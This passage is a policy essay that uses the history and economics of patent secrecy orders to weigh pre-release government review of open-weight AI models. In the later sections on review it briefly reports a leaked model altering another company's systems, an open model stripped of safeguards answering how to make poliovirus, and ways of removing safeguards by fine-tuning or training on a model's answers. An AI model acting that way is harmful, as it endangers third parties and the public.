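Congress dealt with nuclear weapons differently. *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, lists two provisions of American nuclear law beside the secrecy statute. Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids any patent on an invention that is useful solely in atomic weapons. An inventor can patent an invention that also has other uses, but the patent gives no rights over its use in such weapons.

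A secrecy order only delays a patent, but the nuclear rule bars it permanently, so an inventor gains nothing by waiting. Officials applying the nuclear rule also do not have to judge how dangerous each weapon design is, only whether the invention has any other use.

It is easy to decide whether the firing mechanism of a bomb is useful solely for harm, but that test would be useless for most AI models. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in software can also write a company's invoices, so it would never meet the test. An outright exclusion might make sense for a much narrower model, such as one trained only to design dangerous pathogens.

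### The British system

Britain's patent office restricts publication of a sensitive application before it consults the military. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Section 22* (2022), part of the manual on the Patents Act 1977, describes the procedure. An examiner in the office's security section compares each application with a government-supplied list of sensitive material. If something matches, the comptroller, who heads the office, issues directions that prohibit publication. The office writes to the applicant within six weeks of filing, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *National security checks on patent applications*.

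A minister, usually in the Ministry of Defence, then considers for the first time whether the restriction is necessary. Unless the application concerns atomic energy, the ministry needs the applicant's consent to inspect it during the first eighteen months. An applicant who doesn't return the consent form could therefore wait a year and a half for an expert to look at the case. After that, the minister must reconsider the restriction at least once a year, but the office doesn't tell the applicant when this has happened. Nobody can appeal against the comptroller's decision to issue directions.

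The British approach restricts an invention as soon as a danger is spotted, which means some harmless inventions are restricted for a while. The American approach avoids this but relies on the long delay before publication to be safe. The British approach is attractive for model weights because even one early release is permanent, although a mistaken restriction of even a few months would hurt a developer much more than it would hurt most patent applicants.

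British law also allows secrecy directions for inventions whose publication might endanger the public. These directions lapse 21 months after the first filing unless the minister confirms them, and the government gives the comptroller no general guidance on what they should cover. This ground looks better suited than national security to a tool for ordinary criminals, such as a model that helps with fraud or extortion. But a presentation from CIPA (2022), the professional body for British patent attorneys, describes the power as "rarely, if ever, used", so there is almost no experience to learn from.

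The same presentation gives the number of secret applications as around 100 a year. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Facts and figures* (2025) records 18,953 patent applications in 2024, which suggests that very roughly one in 190 is secret, many times the American rate. This may be partly because Britain restricts applications before the ministry has looked at them, but the two countries also attract different mixtures of applications.

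Britain restricts foreign filing less than the United States does. Since the *Patents Act 2004*, British residents have needed permission to file abroad only if an application contains military technology or information that might harm national security or public safety. This saves ordinary inventors some paperwork, but they have to judge for themselves whether their invention is sensitive, whereas in the American licensing system the government decides.

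### Agreements between allies

A secrecy order would be of limited use if an allied country published the inventor's application there. The United States has therefore made agreements with its allies to prevent this, beginning with Italy in 1952. The patent manual lists eighteen countries with reciprocal arrangements. Most are NATO members, and the others include Japan, South Korea and Australia.

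The main NATO agreement lets an inventor whose application is under a secrecy order in one member country file it in another, which then automatically imposes its own order. Some American embassies help handle the papers. Nine of the new American orders in fiscal 2024 covered applications that came from abroad this way. The European Patent Office isn't part of the system, so the applicant must file separately in each country.

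These agreements let inventors seek patent protection in several countries without making the invention public in any of them. They work because the governments already trust one another with military secrets. China, whose developers publish the strongest open-weight models, isn't among them, and the US and Chinese governments seem very unlikely to honour each other's restrictions on weights automatically.

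## What secrecy orders achieved and what they cost

Secrecy orders seem to have kept wartime technology out of public view, but they also held back some later invention. The evidence comes mainly from two studies. Gross examined the American orders of the Second World War, and *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examined orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Economists can rarely study secrecy because they don't know what people are hiding, but they can look back at an invention's history once its secrecy order has ended.

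### The wartime orders

According to army records, the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945. Gross estimates that the final total was about 11,200 and found 8,475 of the applications in government archives. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Applicants had abandoned some of the others, and the government was still keeping the rest secret. Two applications on cryptography became patents only in 2000.

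Secrecy orders were especially common in a few fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, the government had kept secret 45% of those on cryptography and 38% of those on radar. The rates were also high for synthetic rubber and fuel refining. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. Many useful inventions meet both criteria during a world war. The government kept secret the application for the first patent with "penicillin" in its title.

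On 30 August 1945, three days before Japan formally surrendered, the new Commissioner of Patents, Casper Ooms, met the reviewing agencies to discuss how to lift the orders quickly. The War Department wanted some inventions to stay secret, so the agencies got 90 days to list exceptions. All other orders ended on 30 November. The exceptions included applications from the atomic bomb project, which typically took ten to twelve years to become patents.

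Until 1945 the government lifted few orders individually. Only 311 such cases, among 4,837 orders, appear in the records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main wartime research agency. How long an invention stayed secret therefore depended largely on when the inventor had applied. Somebody who applied in the autumn of 1940 might have waited five years, compared with only a few months for somebody who applied in the spring of 1945.

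This accident of timing let Gross estimate the effect of longer secrecy. His main measure was citations, the references that patent examiners make to earlier patents on closely related inventions. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because reviewers had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received about one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, which would have made secrecy appear to encourage invention.

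The orders added about two and a half years to the time before grant for patent applications from 1940 and 1941, roughly doubling it. For applications from 1944 and 1945, the extra delay was too small to distinguish from zero. Gross found no comparable delay for applications that reviewers cleared, so the secrecy caused the delay, not the review.

### Whether the secrets held

If a secret invention had leaked, people would probably have started writing about it. Gross therefore took 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Nearly 100 of them, including "radar", came from secret patents. He measured how often non-secret patents and the books scanned by Google used each word each year from 1935 to 1955.

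Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents followed the same trend as the use of words from other patents. That year, the use of words from secret patents jumped in both other patents and books, and it stayed high until at least 1955. Words from applications that reviewers had cleared showed no such jump in books. This is what one would expect if the orders kept inventions out of print and people began writing about them as soon as they could.

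The test is decent evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, but it doesn't show that secrecy orders alone kept them there. The government also classified its own military research, and some of that presumably became easier to discuss when the war ended. The test also can't detect spying, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained a secret application would have been very unlikely to publish its contents. Gross's conclusion that the programme worked as intended is reasonable if the aim was to prevent publication, but word counts can't show whether enemies learned less.

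### How firms responded

A firm that receives a secrecy order has to decide whether to keep working in a field where the government may also order its next invention kept secret. Gross compared how patenting changed from before the war to after it among firms with different shares of their wartime applications ordered secret. Every established firm he compared had received at least one order, so all of them had worked on inventions the government considered sensitive.

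Firms with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose applications in a field all became secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a similar firm with almost no secret applications. The difference was still about 25 points in 1956–60, more than a decade after nearly all the orders had ended.

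The effect was much larger for small firms (those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940), with a difference of 67 points in the late 1940s and 40 points in 1956–60. The effect was also larger than average for firms without OSRD research contracts. Gross found no statistically clear effect among contractors or large firms. Firms that had worked in only one field before the war were the most likely to stop patenting altogether.

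This pattern makes sense because a contractor had at least one customer for its secret inventions, the government, while a small firm without a contract might have had an invention that it couldn't patent, sell or discuss. A large firm could move its researchers to another field, and might even gain if secrecy also held back its competitors.

Orders could also cause firms to lose patent rights abroad. National Cash Register risked losing its rights in Britain because the American order prohibited it from pursuing its application there.

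It is less clear whether the affected firms invented less or merely stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they cut back their research, and offers a plausible but indirect argument. The wartime effect was strongest among small firms, whereas earlier work suggests that large firms are more likely to switch between patents and trade secrets.

Gross offers two possible reasons why the effect lasted so long. Firms may have found it too expensive to rebuild expertise they had let go, or Congress's decision to continue secrecy orders in peacetime may have put them off. If fear of future orders was part of the reason, a rule for model weights could discourage developers whose models it never restricts. A clear and predictable rule would probably discourage them less.

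### Du Pont's catalogues

A secrecy order could also keep a product off the market, since selling a new chemical may reveal what it is. Gross tested this with the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer and the firm with the most secrecy orders. He searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war.

| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents (45 in total) | Terms from other patents (527 in total) |
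|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 (4%) | 40 (8%) |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 (9%) |
| 1946 | 1 (2%) | 59 (11%) |
| 1949 | 3 (7%) | 61 (12%) |
| 1955–56 | 6 (13%) | 81 (15%) |

No terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 catalogue, whereas about four would have if they had appeared as often as terms from other patents. By the mid-1950s, the two groups appeared at almost the same rate. This is consistent with a restriction on sales that ended in 1945, followed by a delay while products were brought to market.

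However, the evidence is thin because it comes from 45 terms and one company. The pattern came mostly from terms in other companies' patents, so the orders may have stopped Du Pont from buying or licensing chemicals more than from selling its own. The result was also weaker in one version of the test that allowed for scanning errors. If customers found a good substitute elsewhere, the public lost less than the inventor did.

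### Follow-on invention after the war

Secrecy can also hold back people who never receive an order, because they can't build on an invention they don't know about. Gross examined whether later patents ever cited the secret ones, and found an effect only for patents whose owners had no OSRD contract. The last column of the table covers only those patents and compares them with applications from the same field and year that reviewers had considered and cleared.

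| Year of application | Extra time before grant, all secret patents | Chance of ever being cited, non-contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | 6.5 points lower |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | 3.9 points lower |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | 1.7 points lower |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | 2.1 points higher |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | 0.4 points higher |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | 6.4 points higher |

Later patents cited the secret patents from 1945, which spent little time under an order, more often than the cleared ones. One would expect this because the secret inventions were unusually important, but the secret patents from 1940 had lost this advantage. The difference between 1940 and 1945 is about 13 percentage points in the chance of receiving at least one citation. Since about 86% of non-contractors' patents received at least one, Gross describes the secret patents from 1945 as nearly 15% more likely to be cited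 than those from 1940. Of the later years, only 1943 and 1945 differ from 1940 by a statistically clear margin, so the overall trend is more convincing than the figure for any one year.

Several checks support his explanation. The applications that reviewers cleared show no similar trend. Secrecy also did not affect how often firms cited their own patents, as expected, since a firm under an order still knew about its own invention. Longer secrecy led to less use of new words from non-contractors' secret patents in later patent titles, much the same pattern as for citations.

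The share of reviewed applications that became secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, so reviewers were, if anything, becoming less selective. If they had become more selective, the later secret patents would have been better inventions, and the results could have been misleading.

A more serious limitation is that Gross found no effect among OSRD contractors, who accounted for 60% to 80% of secret patents during the war, or across all secret patents combined. The loss of follow-on invention was therefore concentrated in a minority of cases, and the average wartime order had no measurable effect of this kind.

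The contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may have allowed others to build on their work. If so, this modestly supports gated access, because sharing among approved people might prevent much of the loss. But contractors were also larger and better funded than other firms, and their size and funding may have protected them instead.

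### Orders since 1982

De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared secrecy with normal publication, whereas Gross compared longer secrecy with shorter. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been under a secrecy order. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, they looked at the older, public patents on which each secret invention had built.

The reasoning is that a published invention draws other engineers to a line of work, and some of their patents also cite the older invention. If the new invention is kept secret, the older one should get fewer citations than it otherwise would.

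Suppose American companies applied for patents A and B, both on radar antennas, in 1980, and each patent had three citations by 1987. That year, one engineer applies for a patent on an improvement to A, and another applies for one on an improvement to B. The government puts the improvement to A under a secrecy order until 1992, while the patent office publishes the improvement to B as usual. If A then receives two more citations by 1992 and B receives four, A has two fewer than one would expect without the order.

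The researchers matched patents at two levels to make such comparisons fair:

- **The improvements.** They matched each secret patent to ordinary patents from the same technical class and year. They used only patents whose examiners had also handled at least one secret application.
- **The older patents, such as A and B.** These had to share a technical class and application year, and their owners had to be both American or both foreign. They also had to have exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so that both lines of work looked equally promising until then.

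Such strict matching excludes many patents. The researchers first set aside 421 foreign-owned patents, and they could match only 725 of the remaining secret patents at both levels. They then dropped any order that had lasted three years or less. Until late 2000, the American patent office published patents only when it granted them, typically about two years after the application, so a short order added little or no secrecy. The main estimate therefore uses 297 secret patents. These had built on 505 older patents, which the researchers compared with 1,244 matched ones.

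While a secrecy order lasted, the older patents that secret inventions built on received about 1.35 fewer citations than the matched patents. The researchers report this as a 41% reduction, relative to the whole-sample average of 3.31. Relative to the matched patents' average of 3.72, the reduction is about 36%.

The estimate also varies with the method. A statistical model designed for counts gave a fall of 29%, and a stricter form of matching gave 50%. The researchers also counted later patents with similar text, whether or not they cited the older patent. Those figures imply a fall of about a quarter with a loose definition of similarity and about half with a strict one. All the estimates show a fall, so it is safer to say that secrecy substantially reduced follow-on invention than to rely on the 40% figure.

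Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect. This supports the explanation that secrecy caused the loss, because these short orders caused no extra secrecy.

The fall in citations looks like a real reduction in invention, although nobody can count inventions that firms never tried to patent. If engineers had kept inventing but avoided the patent office, defence contractors would have had the most reason to stop filing, because they know most about secrecy orders. But citations from defence contractors fell by about 27% of that group's average, while citations from everyone else fell by about 72% of theirs.

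Citations from more than 500 kilometres away from the older patent's owner fell markedly, but those from closer by showed no statistically clear fall. Engineers who work near one another often share contacts and tackle the same problems, while distant ones depend more on publications, so secrecy seems to have hurt distant engineers most.

### How much silence alone matters

A secrecy order blocks the patent document, conversations, academic papers and sales, and withholds the exclusive right at the same time. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the loss came from the missing document and how much from everything else the inventor couldn't reveal. Gross's study has the same difficulty. A small firm might have left a field because it couldn't learn from others, couldn't sell its invention or had no patent to protect it.

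A change in American patent law provides better evidence about publication alone. For applications filed since late November 2000, the United States publishes most of them after eighteen months. Inventors kept their patent rights and could still sell their products. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) compared 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions, whose publication schedule hadn't changed. They estimated in the working paper that the change brought publication forward by about two years on average, and revised this to about a year and a half in the published version of 2023.

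Earlier publication increased citations to the American patents by 14.7% over ten years. Very similar patents also overlapped less, which suggests that inventors spent less effort repeating each other's work. Secrecy may therefore also lead people to repeat hidden research unknowingly, a harm that counts of follow-on invention don't measure.

An effect of 14.7% is well below 41%, so much of the damage from secrecy orders may come from restrictions other than withholding the patent document. The comparison is rough because the orders in the main estimate lasted at least three years, while the change in the law affected a shorter period. The European patent office was also already publishing the same inventions after eighteen months, so the American change probably had less effect than it would have had on inventions not published elsewhere.

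### Whether the loss lasted

Both studies found that secrecy delayed or prevented follow-on invention, but they give different impressions of what happened later. Gross found that the gap in follow-on invention between longer and shorter secrecy came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and had disappeared among those filed ten or more years after. He calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. His evidence suggests that engineers missed some years of work on the secret inventions, but that the effect wasn't permanent.

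De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no recovery in the first five years after publication. Citations were down 45% over the whole period from the start of the order to five years after its end. That figure includes the years of secrecy, so it would show a loss even if engineers had later returned to the subject in full. Calculated from the study's averages, the older patents behind secret inventions gained 1.34 citations in the five years after publication, compared with 2.51 for the matched patents. That is 47% fewer, so the loss was continuing at much the same rate.

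The findings may be compatible, since de Rassenfosse and colleagues stopped counting after five years and Gross followed patents for much longer. Gross also looked at the secret inventions themselves, all of which had been secret for some time, while the later study looked at the older work behind secret inventions. The end of the war may have drawn attention to the inventions Gross studied, because thousands became public together when many companies were looking for civilian products, whereas the end of a single order in 1992 might have attracted no attention.

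De Rassenfosse offers another explanation in *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* (2024), an article from his university, EPFL. He suggests that by the time an order ends, "the knowledge creation process has taken a different path". That path isn't necessarily worse, since engineers who would have improved a secret antenna may have improved something else, and neither study can fully account for such shifts.

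Gross found that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. He doesn't consider this proof that the orders did little harm overall, because these fields were already growing faster than others and he had no good comparison group. Still, their growth is a reason not to treat a 40% fall in one line of work as a 40% fall in innovation.

### What neither study can show

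Neither study measures the harm that secrecy prevented. That would require knowing which inventions an enemy would have copied, how well the copies would have worked and what the enemy would have done with them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues say that the Invention Secrecy Act achieves its purpose because it makes sensitive technology less visible. Their evidence is the fall in follow-on invention, which they also count as a drawback of secrecy. Less invention by American civilian firms isn't in itself a security benefit, so the fall can't show whether an order was worthwhile.

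Both studies also omit applications that are still secret, because researchers can examine only those the government has released. Gross left out the atomic bomb patents too, since the mass rescission didn't apply to them. The missing inventions probably include some of the most dangerous ones, for which secrecy may have had its largest benefits. They also include the inventions kept secret longest, and those orders may have done the most harm.

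### Why the 40% figure doesn't apply to withheld weights

De Rassenfosse and colleagues compare a secrecy order to a "black hole", because the invention disappears completely until the order ends. A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish research about the model and offer it as a service, which start-ups can use to build products. Only a small permitted group could build on a secret radar design. The model's developer also keeps earning money, so it has less reason to leave the field than a small wartime firm that could neither patent nor sell its invention. Withholding weights therefore probably does less damage to follow-on work than a secrecy order does, at least where outsiders can use a good service.

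But a service can't meet every demand for openness. Researchers who need to alter a model's internal workings, competitors of the developer and users in excluded countries could still lose a great deal. The average loss would depend on how many such people there are and what they would have made with the weights. Patent citations contain no information about either.

The length of the restriction matters too. The 40% estimate comes from orders that lasted more than three years, whereas a developer might withhold weights for only a few months. Orders of less than a year had no detectable effect on follow-on invention, but the patent office wouldn't have published those patents any sooner without them, so this doesn't show that a short delay in releasing weights is harmless. If a developer is ready to publish a model's weights today, any delay keeps them from people who could have started using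 them immediately.

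## Getting a model reviewed before release

A limit on releases can work only if somebody examines a model before its developer publishes the weights. The patent office sees inventions early because inventors submit them, but it has no power over people who publish without applying for a patent. Two American cases from 1978 show the effect of that gap.

### The cryptography cases

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a device for enciphering data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had applied to patent a cheap scrambler for voice calls. Both inventions could make messages harder to intercept, which concerned the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks foreign codes. In the spring of 1978, Davida and Nicolai's group received secrecy orders. They protested publicly, and the government lifted the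 orders before the end of the year.

Other cryptographers had meanwhile published more important work. In August 1977 Scientific American described RSA, a cipher that later protected much of the internet's traffic. Its inventors, three MIT researchers, didn't apply for a patent until December, when a secrecy order would have been pointless. They received the patent in 1983.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said in 1979 that publishing in a journal would not have raised the question of a secrecy order. Inventors therefore risked an order only if they applied for a patent. That makes little sense as a security policy, since a foreign code-maker could learn as much from the journal as from the patent.

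The NSA then tried voluntary review. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could suggest changes, which authors were free to ignore. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. A voluntary scheme can help an author who has overlooked a danger and would rather not cause harm, but it doesn't stop one who thinks the agency is wrong.

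The gap in patent secrecy has since grown. An American inventor can publish an invention and still apply for a patent within a year, and Nestor explains that a 2013 change in the law extended this allowance, particularly for disclosures made abroad. The government may therefore order secrecy for an invention that foreigners have already read about. Nestor would narrow the allowance for inventions covered by the secrecy law and give inventors more warning of what those are. That might repair the patent system, but it wouldn't affect most developers of open weights, because they aren't applying for patents.

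### What could bring a developer to a reviewer

Legally requiring review is the most direct method, because it applies even to developers who would rather avoid it. But legislators have to decide which models the law covers years before they know what those models will be like.

The United States can require an export licence without passing a new law. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the June block on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was such a requirement, and that it covered foreigners even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. A developer of open weights would have even less chance of complying, since it never learns who has the file, so it would in effect need a licence to publish the weights at all.

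Companies that distribute models could also require a review. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that people generally get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law. He wants them to stop carrying models that have failed a safety assessment. They could also refuse to carry a new model until somebody has assessed it, which, unlike a takedown, would work before copies had spread.

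A determined developer could get around such a condition. In 2023, the French company Mistral released its first model by posting a torrent link, which lets people download a file from one another without a central host. But a company that wants business customers needs to be on the large platforms, so most commercial developers would probably accept a review to stay on them.

Governments can also make review a condition of funding. If the US government adopted Hedlin's proposal to pay developers whose open models meet set standards, a review before release could be one of them. This would miss any developer that didn't want the money, including most foreign ones.

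Voluntary review is the quickest kind to set up, but how well it works depends on what happens to those who refuse. Cryptographers could refuse without consequence in 1981, but Jessica Ji of CSET says AI companies in 2026 are less free to do so. She describes the White House's system as "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The June export order showed other companies what officials could do.

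### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict, monitor or promote open weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's report, lists possible restrictions, including outright prohibitions, export controls and mandatory staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps as it gathers evidence about risks.

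The chapter warns that restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries, where developers might publish similar models anyway. Monitoring would let officials respond to evidence, although the government would have to pay for the expertise and companies would have to disclose more. The NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restricting weights for the time being. That was reasonable when open models were much weaker, but monitoring a model after publication can only inform decisions about later models.

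The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a standard measure of the computing used. The rule didn't apply to open-weight models, because American export rules generally don't cover information that is freely available to the public. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when people could already download a stronger model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to comply, so it was never tested in practice.

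President Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

The administration reluctantly changed course in 2026, after AI models had become much better at hacking. PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the draft order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

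The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval.

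This procedure suits a company that plans to serve a few trusted customers before everyone else. A developer that intends to post its weights immediately has no trusted-partner stage, so it is unclear when its 30 days would begin. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons.

Officials showed the finished framework to more than ten companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it wouldn't apply to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, similarly describes a review limited to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber ability, though open models might have to undergo it later if their abilities jumped. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according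 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The administration's review was voluntary when it began in August, but by December it had come to look a lot like licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that a Senate bill requiring official approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

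### Whether to exempt open models

The best reason to exempt open models from the August review was that, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, they didn't yet match the top American models. A small team of reviewers might therefore have learned more by concentrating on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many open-weight developers are also small companies that would find a month's delay expensive.

The review already had a threshold to exclude weak models, so an exemption for open models only matters for those capable enough to exceed it. It would let these models skip review even though nobody can reverse their release. If the concern is the burden on small companies, the government could give them a simpler test and a faster answer.

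MacCarthy gives an example of what the exemption would permit. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that business decision should excuse Meta from the testing a closed model would get, and thinks that if anything it calls for more testing.

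Some opponents argue that review would be futile because users can strip the safeguards from an open model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their answers. This reply is weak because a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. The reviewer should test the model without its safeguards.

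Another objection, from Amodei, is that a ban would stop only legitimate businesses. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He thinks a ban would push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary users wouldn't go. That would probably reduce petty cybercrime, but it would help less against a pandemic weapon, where one competent user could be enough. Amodei's objection applies to weights that are already public, whereas a review before publication takes place while the developer still has the only copy.

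MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which were mainly resisting a ban on Chinese open models. Small developers may not have gained much from the exemption. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. If the government extends the review to open models, their developers will face rules that their largest competitors have already read. Stan also reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published.

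### What laws and bills require before publication

The European Union's AI Act applies to any model made available in the EU, including one that a foreign developer posts on Hugging Face. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that the Act frees open-source models from most duties unless they pose "systemic risk", but complains that it leaves "open source" ambiguous. The European Commission settled much of this ambiguity in guidelines issued in July 2025, under which a model can count as open source without its training data, but not if its licence restricts use.

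The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model against theft. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish the weights. The Commission can later order the developer to withdraw the model, but this power is much less effective once people have downloaded the weights.

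California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions, by the time they release it. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Neither state requires a developer to wait for an official to read the report before releasing the model.

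Publishing the report on release day is tolerable for a closed model, but with open weights, a reader who spots a serious problem does so too late for the developer to recall the model.

Most federal proposals have copied this timing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds it in a draft called the Great American AI Act. The same timing is in the July version of a bipartisan House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records as referred to two committees on 23 July. The bill's one direct provision on weights lists their release among the changes to a model that can trigger a new report, so a company that already sold a model as a service might have to reassess it before publishing the weights.

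The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a release that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That could stop publication only if the Secretary heard about the danger in time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), independent assessors would have to report such a risk within 72 hours. However, only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an assessor, so a start-up could publish a dangerous open model without outside review.

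| Law or bill | Models covered | Duty before publishing weights | Does the developer have to wait for an official? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | No |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report, at the latest on release | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | No |
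| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report, at the latest on release | No, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Obtain approval | Yes |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release. Hashim and colleagues compare it with a revised FRONTIER Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of them by early December. Senator Maria Cantwell has also proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

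The industry is divided. Gao reports that Anthropic supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block risky models. Google prefers voluntary audits, checked by an industry-backed body under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on the models themselves. Large closed developers can afford licensing more easily than start-ups can, so their support for it isn't proof that it is well designed.

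A simpler option lies between a same-day report and a licence. A developer could notify the reviewer a fixed time before publication, perhaps 30 days, and be free to publish if the reviewer hadn't objected by then. The six-month rule on filing patents abroad works roughly this way. The time limit would protect developers from a slow reviewer. It would also push the reviewer to have enough staff, because missing a deadline could allow a dangerous model to be released.

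### Choosing the models to review

Most of these laws and bills select models by the amount of computing used to train them. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and an official can check it against invoices for chips and electricity. But it is only a rough guide to danger. De Gregorio warns that a rigid threshold includes harmless models trained with a lot of computing and misses dangerous ones trained with less.

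The problem gets worse as training methods improve, because models then need less computing power to reach a given ability. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. They could exempt more models if large ones proved harmless, but they would need a new law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

Popularity is even less suitable, because downloads can't trigger a review before release. Nobody can download a model until its developer publishes it. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* describes a disclosure bill that covers models with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, as well as those above 10²⁶ operations. For disclosure, downloads are a reasonable way to decide which models developers should explain to the public.

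A list of sensitive subjects works well for patents because each application describes a particular invention. It can't sort general-purpose models, because nearly all of them can answer some chemistry questions and write some code. It would be more useful for specialised models. A small model trained on virus data might be well below every computing threshold, but a list that included pathogens would still cover it.

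Measured ability is the closest of these criteria to what a reviewer wants to know, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs review. Developers could run a short standard test in each hazardous field, similar to the patent office's two-minute screening, and send the reviewer any model that exceeded a set score. They could use a computing threshold to decide which models needed the short test, provided that the threshold was fairly low and that specialised models in sensitive fields were tested whatever their size. Developers might cheat or test carelessly, so the reviewer would need to repeat some of the tests.

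### Whether the criteria can be public

A developer can't comply with criteria it has never seen, but published criteria might show an enemy what the government fears. Patent offices have faced this problem for decades.

The 1971 American list of sensitive subjects is public because the Federation of American Scientists obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. The entries Nestor cites include chemical warfare agents, solar generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. One entry covers any weapons system whose components "would bring about a unique result or results". Later lists, including the 2009 edition, which the Federation has also posted, have come out almost entirely redacted.

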